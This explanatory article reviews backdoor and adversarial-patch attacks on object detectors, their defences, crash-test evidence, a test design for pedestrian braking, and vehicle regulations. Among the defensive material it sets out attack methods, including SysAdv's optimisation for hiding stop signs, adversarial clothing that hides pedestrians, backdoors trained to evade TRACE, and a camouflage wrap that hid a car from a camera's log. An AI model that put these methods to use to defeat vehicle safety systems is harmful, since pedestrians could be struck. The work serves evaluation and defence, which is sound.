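A buyer can check a detector for a backdoor before using it. ODSCAN, by Cheng and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the trigger. It picks pairs of classes that an attack might connect, such as "person" and "car", then searches for a small patch that reliably makes the detector mistake one for the other. Since ordinary adversarial patches can also do this, ODSCAN checks the confidence of the resulting boxes as well as the success rate.

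According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, ODSCAN classified 594 models with 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for earlier methods, and took a few hundred seconds per model. The report defends the assumption that triggers are patches by arguing that other kinds are hard to produce in the real world. A sticker on a sign fits this assumption, but a bear T-shirt that folds with the body fits it less well, and a person under an umbrella does not fit it at all.

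*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* tested ODSCAN on 216 models whose backdoors affect every object in the scene, and ODSCAN flagged none of them. Its search starts from a link between two particular classes, which these attacks don't create. It also looks for a single-colour patch, but some of the triggers were chessboards. More than tripling the number of search steps didn't help.

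The same study proposes DistScan, which checks a detector for backdoors without looking for a trigger. It runs the detector on clean images, counts how often each class appears among the candidate boxes before NMS, and compares these shares with the class frequencies in the training data. Poisoned training tends to shift the shares even when the images contain no trigger. DistScan classified 97% of models correctly and wrongly flagged at most one of 18 clean models in any setting. These results are somewhat optimistic, since the study chose each threshold to maximise accuracy on the models being tested.

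DistScan works only if the buyer knows the true class frequencies. An attacker who trained the model may also supply those frequencies, and could adjust them to match the backdoored model.

Django is another scanner that reconstructs triggers. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that both Django and ODSCAN need the model's weights and training data, although the TrojAI report describes ODSCAN as using only a few clean images. A company that rents a detector through an online service would have neither the weights nor the training data.

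### Spotting a trigger while the detector runs

TRACE, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, checks each incoming image and needs only the detector's output. It uses two tests:

- To find triggers that create false objects or labels, it blends about 30 different backgrounds faintly into the image. The detector's confidence in real objects varies with the background, but its response to a trigger stays almost constant.
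- To find triggers that hide objects, it pastes a small stop sign at many positions. A detector normally recognises a stop sign anywhere, but its confidence falls sharply near a hiding trigger. If the sign covers the trigger, the hidden object may reappear.

Real stop signs cause false alarms in TRACE's first test because the detector's confidence in them is as steady as its confidence in a trigger. TRACE therefore compares each suspicious object with reference pictures of its class and ignores close matches. High-visibility vests and staff uniforms also have standard colours, so it would be worth testing whether they cause false alarms too. Crowds could make the problem worse because TRACE judges an image by its most suspicious object, and a street with 50 people gives 50 chances for a false alarm.

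The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a random image with a trigger is rated more suspicious than a random clean one. Chance is 0.5, and the average was 0.82 to 0.91, depending on the detector and dataset. Because triggers are rare, even a defence with a high AUROC can raise far more false alarms than it catches triggers. If one image in 10,000 contains a trigger, a rule that catches 90% of triggers and wrongly flags 10% of clean images would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every trigger it catches.

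The attack with the most realistic trigger used two ordinary objects appearing together, such as a person and an umbrella. On COCO and PASCAL VOC, TRACE's scores were lowest for this attack with every detector tested, ranging from 0.75 to 0.82. The study doesn't report a test with a physical trigger in front of a camera.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade TRACE. Their results for hiding objects don't support their conclusion that evasion isn't worthwhile for the attacker. One such backdoor still succeeded 75% of the time while lowering TRACE's AUROC to 0.58, little better than chance.

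A defence that rejects suspicious images would leave a car without detections for those frames. ODPure, by Zeng and colleagues, tries to remove the trigger's effect instead. It makes 45 damaged copies of each image by applying 15 effects, such as blur and snow, at three strengths each, and repairs each copy with an image generator. It then keeps only objects that the detector finds in roughly the same place in at least ten copies.

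This defence works best against attacks that create phantom objects, because a false box has to reappear in many copies of the image. With a chessboard trigger, it reduced the success rate of these attacks to zero and that of hiding attacks from 69–100% to 19–28%. Zeng and colleagues also tried a Poké Ball sticker, to represent a real object that the image generator might restore. With this trigger, hiding attacks succeeded 18–35% of the time, and one misclassification attack succeeded 46% of the time. Plain white squares were even harder to remove, which is a concern because BadDet+ uses a plain blue square.

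Repairing 45 copies of every frame is probably too slow for a car, though it could suit a later review of recorded images. The sticker was also added digitally to photographs from COCO and PASCAL VOC. ODPure relies on image damage to break the trigger, but some attackers, like Qian and colleagues, train their backdoors to survive disruptive changes.

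## Does a missed detection endanger people in a complete system?

When an attack gets past every defence, the car may still stop in time, because driving systems don't act on single frames. A tracker, a planner and a brake controller come after the detector, and other sensors may pick up a pedestrian the detector missed. The attack endangers someone only if it delays braking until the car can't stop in time.

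### How long can a car go without detecting someone?

A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next. It predicts where each object should appear, matches new boxes to these predictions, and keeps an object for a while even if no box matches. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) report that the driving software Baidu Apollo starts a track after four detections in a row and deletes it after six misses in a row. They also tested a setting that deletes a track after 40 misses. At 20 frames a second, these limits are 0.3 and 2 seconds.

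A single missed frame therefore changes almost nothing once a track exists, but scattered misses do more harm before the track starts. If the detector misses a pedestrian in every fourth frame, it still detects them in 75% of frames but never in four consecutive frames, so Apollo's rule would never start a track.

Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second, towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The detector normally detects a pedestrian at 40 metres, the tracker needs four frames (0.2 seconds), and the car then brakes at 6 m/s². The braking distance is v²/2a = 13.9²/12, or about 16 metres.

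| Unbroken misses, starting at 40 m | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 m | Stops 21 m short |
| One frame | 36 m | Stops 20 m short |
| 1 second | 23 m | Stops 7 m short |
| 1.5 seconds | 16 m | Stops just short |
| 2 seconds | 9 m | Hits the pedestrian at 32 km/h |
| 3 seconds | None | Hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h |

Here the car can fail to detect the pedestrian for about 1.5 seconds and still avoid hitting them, but for far less time if something blocks its view. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead, two missed frames are enough for the car to hit them, though only at about 6 km/h.

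A per-frame success rate is a poor guide to how long misses last. If each frame had an independent 70% chance of a miss, the chance of six misses in a row would be 12%, and the chance of 40 in a row would be less than one in a million. Successive frames are nearly identical, so real misses cluster and long runs are more likely than this. *AdvSerial* optimised its clothing to produce such runs.

### Stop signs in a simulated car

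Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs with three published hiding attacks and filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away on sunny days. They measured how often four detectors found the signs at each distance, then used these rates in a driving simulation. For example, if a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames at a given distance, the simulator randomly deleted 60% of the sign's boxes at that distance. The simulated car had a tracker, Apollo's planner and OpenPilot's speed control. It approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

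None of the attacks made the car run a stop sign that it would otherwise have obeyed, although one had a per-frame success rate of 71%. Wang and colleagues explain that most misses happened too far from the sign to affect whether the car stopped. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres away, YOLOv3 still detected one of the attacked signs in 90% of frames, so the tracker registered it in time for the car to stop.

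YOLOv2's 71% miss rate is also less impressive when compared with its performance on unaltered signs. It never detected an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same distances as the 71%, it missed the unaltered sign in about 66% of frames, so the attack added only 5 percentage points.

The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. When it braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², one of the same attacks made it run the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system.

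Wang and colleagues then designed SysAdv, an attack for the whole system, which changes the optimisation in two ways. First, it samples sign sizes in proportion to how often they appear as a car approaches, whereas earlier attacks sampled all sizes equally often. A sign's width in the image is s = f·L/D, where f is the camera's focal length, L the sign's real width and D its distance. At constant speed, the number of frames at each width is therefore proportional to 1/s², so the car records many more frames with a small sign than with a large one. Second, SysAdv considers only distances from which the car could still stop.

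With both changes, the car ran the sign in 72% of runs on average, compared with 20% and 28% for each change alone. Against YOLOv5, the rate was 100% at 35 mph but only 10% at 25 mph, even with an extra smoothness term. A faster car has to recognise the sign from farther away, where the pattern works best.

These figures are for an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. However, the simulation deletes boxes at random, which breaks up the long runs of misses that real video may contain, so it could underestimate some attacks.

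The results for pedestrians are more worrying. Wang and colleagues digitally added Xu and colleagues' T-shirt pattern to real videos and again fed the detection rates into the simulator. The table shows the share of ten runs in which the car hit the pedestrian, with the original pattern and with the SysAdv version.

| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 20% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 70% |
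| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 10% / 80% |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 60% / 90% |

The study gives no collision rate for a pedestrian in plain clothes. YOLOv2 couldn't detect a clean stop sign beyond 20 metres, so it may also have detected ordinary pedestrians too late at the higher speeds. The difference between the two patterns on YOLOv5 is better evidence of the attack's effect, because the detector's ordinary weaknesses can't explain it.

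### Sign recognition in four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), largely the same team, then tested four commercially sold cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. The cars were 2023 and 2024 models chosen from a published list of five, but the paper does not name them. Two of them recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits. The researchers computed three hiding attacks on each of two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations of attack, car and sign. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons.

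The cars displayed the clean signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never hid the sign in three runs. The other two hid it in all three, and both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 52% in the papers that introduced the attacks. A combination that failed three times out of three could still have a true success rate of up to about 70%, so each result is weak evidence on its own. Together, the 28 failures are good evidence that the attacks don't work on production cars in general.

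Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason. They showed each car a sign for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A hiding attack on such a car has to succeed at every moment when the system could store the sign, while a phantom sign needs to succeed only once:

hidden throughout = f₁ · f₂ · … · f(m), with m = d/(v·t)

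phantom stored at least once = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f(m))

Here d is the distance over which the car can normally detect the sign, v is the car's speed, t is the time it needs to store a sign, and each f is the attack's success rate in one stretch of road. By this measure, the success rate of the most effective of the three attacks fell from 87% to 45%, even with full knowledge of the detector. The other two fell from 57% to 7% and from 48% to 5%. The true rates are probably higher, because the formula treats the stretches as independent, and a pattern that works in one is likely to work in the next.

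Poor transfer to an unknown detector seems to explain most of the failed attacks in the road tests better than memory does. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it.

The low test speed also gave the cars more chances to detect the sign. Suppose d is 30 metres, t is 1 second and the attack succeeds 80% of the time in every stretch. At 35 mph there are about two stretches and the sign stays hidden in 65% of approaches, but at 5 mph there are about 13 and it stays hidden in 5%. This kind of memory wouldn't protect pedestrians in the same way, because a walking person's stored position is soon wrong.

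### Follow-up tests in 2025 and 2026

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a SysAdv patch on a stop sign in a simulator that runs the detector and the brakes together. The car began to stop once the detector had found the sign in three frames within a short time, at least two of them consecutive. It stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h without the patch, but missed stops rose quickly with speed when the patch was on the sign.

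Lighting had a large effect on how often the car missed stops. Wu and colleagues adjusted the patch's lightness to match its surroundings, as shade or dull weather might. At 40 km/h, the car missed more than 50% of stops with a 60% adjustment, but just above 10% with a full adjustment. A simulator that draws the patch too bright could therefore greatly exaggerate the danger.

The printed patch was less dangerous than the simulated one. Outdoors, it had no effect from 20 to 12 metres away, then hid the sign in 78% of frames from 12 to 8 metres and in all of them from 8 to 4 metres. A car travelling at 40 km/h should still have had time to stop. It takes about 0.7 seconds to get from 20 to 12 metres, which gives the detector 14 frames to detect the sign, and needs about 10 metres to brake at 6 m/s².

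Tracking isn't a guaranteed safeguard. *PapMOT* (2025) describes printed patches that disrupt how the tracker matches people between frames. An attack can also do harm without hiding an object completely. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), altered stop signs only lowered the detection score, yet the simulated car braked late.

Evidence from real vehicles and pedestrians is limited. Cao and colleagues filmed their patch from a car moving at about 7 km/h. At that speed the car could stop within about 30 centimetres, so the film can't show what would happen at 50 km/h. At USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session*, researchers demonstrated attacks on pedestrian detection with a real vehicle running Autoware, but a demonstration doesn't provide a collision rate.

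Patterned clothes may also make a car stop for no reason. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) simulated pedestrians wearing a picture of a red flower, altered to resemble a stop sign to the detector. A lone pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, and neither did two who stood still. Two who kept pace with the car, each wearing half of the picture, stopped it five times.

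The researchers conclude that an attack has to persist to affect the vehicle, and the comparison between walking and standing supports this. The evidence for the adversarial pattern itself is weaker. The altered flower stopped the car five times, the unaltered flower three times and plain clothes once, and ten runs are too few to distinguish five stops from three. The driving model also reported the pedestrians less often when they wore either flower, averaging 1.6 times per run with the altered one and 0.9 with the unaltered one, compared with 4.6 for plain clothes.

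### Braking failures without an attacker

Cars on sale can fail to detect pedestrians at night even without an attack. In a study published in January 2025, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The tests varied the dummy's clothing (black, white, a reflective jacket or reflective strips) and the lighting at the crossing (none, 10 lux or 20 lux).

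Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. The Honda and the Mazda didn't slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips. The collision rates combine all the clothes and lighting levels, so they measure failure at night in general, not the effect of reflective clothing.

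The strips follow the limbs and joints, which helps drivers recognise a walking person. Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention* quotes IIHS researcher David Kidd saying that the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors". IIHS suggests that the cameras or other hardware may be inadequate, or that the detection software may be too brittle to handle changes in a person's appearance. A crash test can't show which explanation is right, because it records only the car's behaviour and not the detector's output.

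AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) tested newer cars, also at 40 km/h, with low-beam headlights and no street lighting. The cars avoided a dummy in ordinary clothes in 12 of 20 night runs, whereas the 2019 versions of the same models had hit it every time.

By day, the Honda Accord always stopped for the dummy, whether the dummy wore ordinary clothes or high-visibility work clothes. At night, the Accord avoided the dummy in two of five runs with ordinary clothes, but with the work clothes it hit the dummy in all five runs without braking or giving a warning. The Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in all ten night runs, regardless of the dummy's clothes.

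AAA's measurements also show that real systems can tolerate little delay. In two night runs, the Accord started braking 9 to 10 metres from the dummy and stopped in time. In another, it started at 6 metres, about a quarter of a second later, and hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h. The Camry stopped with 1.3 to 2.1 metres to spare at night, which it covers in less than 0.2 seconds at 40 km/h. These systems brake late, perhaps to avoid stopping needlessly, so a run of misses just before braking could cause a collision even if it lasted much less than the 1.5 seconds in the example above.

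In ordinary night driving, natural detection failures seem to be a much larger risk than attacks. Every pedestrian is exposed to them, while an attack requires someone to prepare a pattern that works on that particular car. AAA cites an estimate of 7,318 pedestrians killed in US crashes in 2023, about 77% of them at night. Most of those deaths are not evidence of how well automatic braking works, but they show how many people a better night-time system might protect.

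The crash tests and the attack studies can't be compared directly, because the attacks on production cars targeted signs in bright sunshine and the braking tests used pedestrian dummies in the dark. A fair comparison would test the same car at night against the same dummy in ordinary, reflective and adversarial clothes, and nobody seems to have published one. An attack would add the most risk to a system that otherwise works. The Accord already missed the dummy in work clothes every time, so an attacker could hardly make it worse, but a pattern that made the Camry miss the dummy would create a danger that the tests didn't find.

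### A patterned Toyota and a Flock camera

In surveillance, a missed detection leaves a gap in a log. At the Def Con security conference in August 2026, a cybersecurity professional named Swearingen presented noRecognition, a set of patterns meant to hide people and vehicles from detection software. Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, as quoted by TechSpot.

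The camera recorded the car normally, but its software logged nothing, according to Bitdefender. Swearingen found the pattern by automatically testing and adjusting designs 31 million times, and said the car's wheels were a problem. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* notes that Swearingen's material contains little technical explanation. Flock doesn't appear to have published a technical reply.

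If the account is accurate, the pattern did something fairly hard, because a camera that logs a car after one good detection has several chances as the car passes. The pattern has to work throughout the pass, as an attack must against a car that remembers signs. But this is a demonstration by Swearingen, who also offers the patterns on T-shirts through Kickstarter, and it is much weaker evidence than even a small controlled study. To support a success rate, he would need to report repeated passes at known speeds and light levels, and how often the same camera logged the same Yaris without the wrap.

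## How should an evaluation for safety-critical use be designed?

Swearingen's demonstration suggests that a pattern can hide a car from one camera. But a company putting a detector in a vehicle has to know how often the detector will fail, in which conditions, and how many of those failures an attacker can cause. Its engineers should write the test plan before they film anything, because once they have seen the results, they can too easily choose a distance or confidence threshold that makes the system look safe.

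Suppose a city car drives at up to 50 km/h, and an attacker wants its emergency braking system to overlook a pedestrian.

### Conditions, attacker and harm

Engineers should first list the roads, speeds, light and weather in which the car may rely on the system. Each condition needs a measured value. "Night" could mean 20 lux under a street lamp or almost no light at all, so they should record the light that falls on the pedestrian and the camera's exposure settings. They also have to keep the model version, output head, input size, confidence threshold and tracker rules the same throughout the evaluation. If any of these change later, the old results may no longer apply.

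Next they decide what the attacker knows and can do. A reasonable plan tests three levels:

- The attacker prints a pattern that somebody else has published. This is cheap to test, but usually the weakest attack.
- The attacker designs a pattern on substitute detectors, without access to the real one.
- The attacker has a copy of the whole system, including any defence, and designs an adaptive attack against it.

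The third level is the safest basis for a decision. A car maker can't easily rule it out, because anybody can buy the car and take its computer apart.

The plan also limits how much of the body the pattern may cover and how long the attack team may work on it. The team should include dusk and street lamps among the random changes it samples. Otherwise, the pattern may fail in the dark only because the team didn't prepare it for those conditions. The team then freezes the design, and filming takes place at a location the team hasn't used before.

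An evaluation of a car's pedestrian detection should test whether the car could stop in time to avoid a collision, rather than count missed frames. In the earlier braking example, the car needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so a clip counts as a failure if the tracker hasn't confirmed the pedestrian by the time the car is 16 metres away. The system has 1.7 seconds to do this if the pedestrian comes into view at 40 metres, 1 second at 30 metres, and 0.3 seconds at 20 metres. For a camera that logs passers-by, the equivalent failure is a person passing without being logged at all.

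### From 108 scenes to 12

Suppose the engineers choose these levels:

- four kinds of light: daylight, dusk, street lamps, and no street lamps;
- three kinds of occlusion: nothing hidden, legs hidden, and half of the chest hidden;
- three crowd densities: the pedestrian alone, with four bystanders spread out, and with the same four close together;
- three distances at which the pedestrian comes into view: 20, 30 and 40 metres.

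The occlusion levels test hiding the person separately from hiding the pattern, and the crowd levels change the spacing while keeping the number of bystanders fixed. A full grid has 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 cells. If the pedestrian wears plain clothes, a non-adversarial pattern and the attack pattern in turn in each cell, there are 324 test conditions.

A much smaller plan can still include every pair of levels, such as dusk with hidden legs, or a close crowd at 40 metres. There are 63 such pairs, and 12 scenes cover them all:

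| | Nothing hidden | Legs hidden | Half of the chest hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | Alone, 20 m | Spread out, 30 m | Close together, 40 m |
| Dusk | Spread out, 40 m | Close together, 20 m | Alone, 30 m |
| Street lamps | Close together, 30 m | Alone, 40 m | Spread out, 20 m |
| No street lamps | Alone, 30 m | Spread out, 40 m | Close together, 20 m |

Covering every pair of levels takes at least 12 scenes, because the four light levels and three occlusion levels alone make 12 pairs. With three outfits, those 12 scenes give 36 combinations instead of 324.

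This saving means the table can miss failures that need three conditions at once. For example, darkness and hidden legs both lower a pedestrian's score, and a close neighbour's box may then displace theirs during NMS. The table includes each pair of darkness, hidden legs and a close crowd, but never all three together. It covers 48 of the 135 possible combinations of three levels. Covering all 135 takes 36 scenes, each with three outfits, for 108 combinations of scene and outfit.

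A 12-scene plan also makes failures hard to explain. A close crowd without street lamps appears only once, at 20 metres and with half of the chest hidden. If the car fails in that scene, the engineers can't tell which condition caused the failure.

They could therefore use the 12 scenes as a minimum and add any combination they identify as important in their risk analysis, starting with the missing one above. They could also run all 108 cells in a simulator to look for other weak spots, then film those. Simulators reproduce sensor noise and exposure less reliably, so a good simulated result at night shouldn't replace real footage. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, has an annex on judging whether a manufacturer's virtual test tools are credible.

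### Three outfits and a check on the attack

The plain clothes give the clean baseline. The second outfit needs a pattern as bold as the adversarial one but without its structure. The engineers could make this by cutting the adversarial pattern into small squares and shuffling them, which keeps the colours and most of the contrast. The squares have to be small because some adversarial textures still fool the detector when only a random piece is visible.

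Suppose in one scene the system fails in 6% of clips with plain clothes, 10% with the shuffled pattern and 40% with the attack. Wearing a bold print then accounts for about 4 percentage points and the adversarial design for 30. An engineer needs this breakdown to repair the detector, but the decision to let the car drive in that scene depends on the 40% failure rate under attack.

Light changes quickly at dusk, so each group should repeat the same walk in all three outfits within a few minutes, wearing the outfits in random order. In crowded scenes, evaluators have to track each person separately so that they don't count a neighbour's box as the wearer's.

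As a control, the team should confirm before the main test that the printed pattern works in good light against the detector it was designed for. If it doesn't, the print may be faulty or the attack weak, and correct detections in the other scenes would be little evidence that the system resists attack.

Driving at real people at 50 km/h is too dangerous, so the engineers can film most clips from a slow car or a trolley and speed up the footage to match. Footage filmed this way has somewhat less motion blur, so they also need a smaller set of full-speed runs with dummies on a test track.

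### Why 11,000 frames can amount to 16 trials

Suppose the attack succeeds in all 16 of 16 independent clips. The true success rate could still be lower than 100%, because a weaker attack will sometimes succeed 16 times in a row. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the rate p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

p¹⁶ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.83

The test therefore supports a success rate of at least about 83%. If the same clips contain 11,000 frames and a tester treats each one as a separate trial, the formula gives 0.05^(1/11,000), or 99.97%. This overstates the certainty because consecutive frames show the same person, shirt, street and light a fraction of a second apart, so if the attack works in one frame, it will probably work in the next.

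Statisticians estimate how many independent trials a clustered sample is worth with the formula

n(effective) = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number in each clip, and ρ measures how similar results within a clip are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 16 clips of about 690 frames each, 11,000 frames are equivalent to about 158 independent trials if ρ is 0.1, 32 if it is 0.5 and 18 if it is 0.9.

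Clips aren't necessarily independent either. Sixteen clips of one volunteer on one evening support conclusions only about that volunteer and that evening. The engineers need to vary the wearer, the copy of the print, the street and the night. If results differ more between wearers than between clips of the same wearer, the number of wearers limits how much the engineers can conclude.

The same calculation shows how many clips it takes to support a claim of safety. These are the numbers needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below a chosen limit:

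| Failure rate to rule out | Clips, if none may fail | Clips, if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Sixteen clips without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 17%. Filming can therefore rule out frequent failures but can't show that failures are as rare as road safety normally requires.

### The worst scene decides

An average over scenes can hide a serious weakness. If the attack causes failures in 60% of clips in one of the 12 scenes and none in the others, the average is 5%. For natural failures, an average weighted by how often each condition occurs is still useful, because it predicts how many people the car will endanger in normal traffic. But an attacker can wait for a dark evening and a crowded crossing, so the evaluation should report the attack's failure rate in the worst scene, next to the rates for plain clothes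 and the shuffled pattern in that scene.

The worst result in a small test is partly bad luck. If the true failure rate is 10% in all 12 scenes and each scene has 16 clips, there is a 57% chance that at least one scene will show a rate of 25% or more. The engineers should film the worst scene again and use only the new clips to estimate its rate.

One possible pass criterion is 95% confidence, in every scene, that the failure rate under attack is below 5%. Engineers don't have to correct for the number of scenes, because a car whose true failure rate is above 5% in even one scene has at most a 5% chance of passing that scene, and therefore of passing the whole test.

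Requiring a system to pass in every scene can fail good systems. A car that fails on average once in 1,000 clips, whatever the scene, has only a 49% chance of completing 59 clips without a failure in each of 12 scenes. With 93 clips per scene and one failure allowed in each, its chance of passing rises to 95%. Filming 93 clips for each combination of scene and outfit means 3,348 clips, or about 112 hours at two minutes each. The full grid would take about 1,000 hours.

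The 5% limit is an example. The right limit depends on how likely an attack is and on what else could prevent the collision, such as radar or an attentive driver. The plan also needs separate limits for failures when people wear plain clothes and for braking when nobody is there, since a company could otherwise pass by making the car brake at everything. If the system fails the test only in scenes without street lamps, the company could restrict it to daylight and lit streets instead of abandoning it.

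### Backdoors need a different kind of test

This grid works for patches because the testers have the pattern, but only the attacker knows a backdoor's trigger. A detector could pass every scene and still fail to detect anyone wearing one particular T-shirt. No list of scenes could include every T-shirt, so the engineers have to examine where the model came from as well as how it behaves.

Evaluators should keep a record of who supplied the images, annotations, starting weights and training service, with a digital fingerprint of each file so that nobody can swap it unnoticed. They can also check a random sample of the annotations. *TransCAB* needed 20 poisoned images among 14,041. An inspector who checks 1,000 random images has a 77% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, and needs to check about 1,950 for a 95% chance. The inspector has to look at the shrunken images, because this kind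 of poisoning is invisible at full size.

The next step is to run model scanners, preferably several that work in different ways, such as ODSCAN and DistScan, since one may catch a backdoor that another misses. A clean result is useful evidence but doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor.

Finally, the engineers can use existing photographs to check recall for people near other everyday objects, as they do for people near umbrellas or in front of cars, and investigate any object near which recall is unusually low. This can't expose a trigger such as a shirt that appears in none of the photographs, so the records of origin are the main protection against that kind of trigger.

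### What current rules require

Five texts matter most to the maker of this car. The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) contains the current UN rules on vehicle cyber security. FMVSS 127 is a US safety standard for emergency braking. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary international standards. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems.

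| | Status in December 2026 | Deliberate attacks | Natural conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | In force where countries have adopted it | Yes, but doesn't name patches or poisoned data | No |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary, published in 2022 | Excludes them | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, published in 2024 | Not named in its scope | Yes |
| FMVSS 127 | Compliance due in September 2029, delay to 2031 proposed | No | Daylight, darkness, an obstructed pedestrian |
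| AI Act, Article 15 | Doesn't apply directly to cars | Yes, names adversarial examples and data poisoning | Yes, in general terms |

Regulation 155 applies in the EU and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States. It covers cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one electronic control unit. The manufacturer must do an "exhaustive risk assessment", test its protections before approval, and report to the approval authority on new attacks at least once a year. The authority also tests a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, focusing on the risks the assessment rates as high. If a manufacturer rates printed patterns as a low risk, the authority may never test them.

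The regulation doesn't mention machine learning. It defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a printed shirt doesn't touch the electronics. Its list of threats includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, but the example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The listed remedy for such tampering is to prevent unauthorised access, which wouldn't prevent an attack using a printed shirt.

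Backdoors fit the regulation better. The list includes software "engineered to enable an attack", and manufacturers must identify and manage risks from their suppliers. A company with no record of its training images' sources would struggle to show that it had done so.

Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk" beyond those on the list, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Summary of Vehicle Cyber Security Workshop* (2022) records a warning that the list shouldn't become a checklist. An authority could therefore ask about adversarial patches under the current text. The amendments that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists for discussion this spring are mostly about other matters, such as remote operators, separately approved components and converted vehicles.

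ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as low sun blinding a camera or a detector failing to recognise a half-hidden pedestrian. It would be a good basis for choosing the light, occlusion and crowd levels, but it excludes cybersecurity threats, which other standards cover. ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach to AI in road vehicles, covering insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults in AI components. A company that follows both might test the plain-clothes arm thoroughly without ever filming the other two arms.

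FMVSS 127 comes closest to requiring particular scenes. It applies to new US passenger cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), these vehicles must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them automatically at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). The trade association SEMA reported that the 2023 proposal specified night tests with lower-beam and upper-beam headlights. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the test with an obstructed pedestrian.

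To pass, the car must avoid any contact with the target, and two further tests check for needless braking, according to a reprint of the rule by the J. J. Keller Compliance Network. These criteria are much closer to the harm that matters than a per-frame detection rate is. However, the standard has no tests for crowds or attacks.

The rule is also years from taking effect. On 24 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a proposal that is still open to comment, so the 2029 date stands for now. One reason the agency gives for the delay is that cars from the 2025 model year still have trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light.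 Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary.

Article 15 of the AI Act describes the attacks most precisely. It requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. But Article 15 will affect cars only indirectly. The Act lists EU vehicle-approval law in Section B of its Annex I, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves only a few of the Act's articles, not including Article 15, in force for products in that section. The European Commission still has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

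Article 15 will apply to some other detectors first. From 2 December 2027, it covers stand-alone systems on the Act's high-risk list. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI Enters into Force* gives traffic management as an example. For factory and warehouse machines that stop for people, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.
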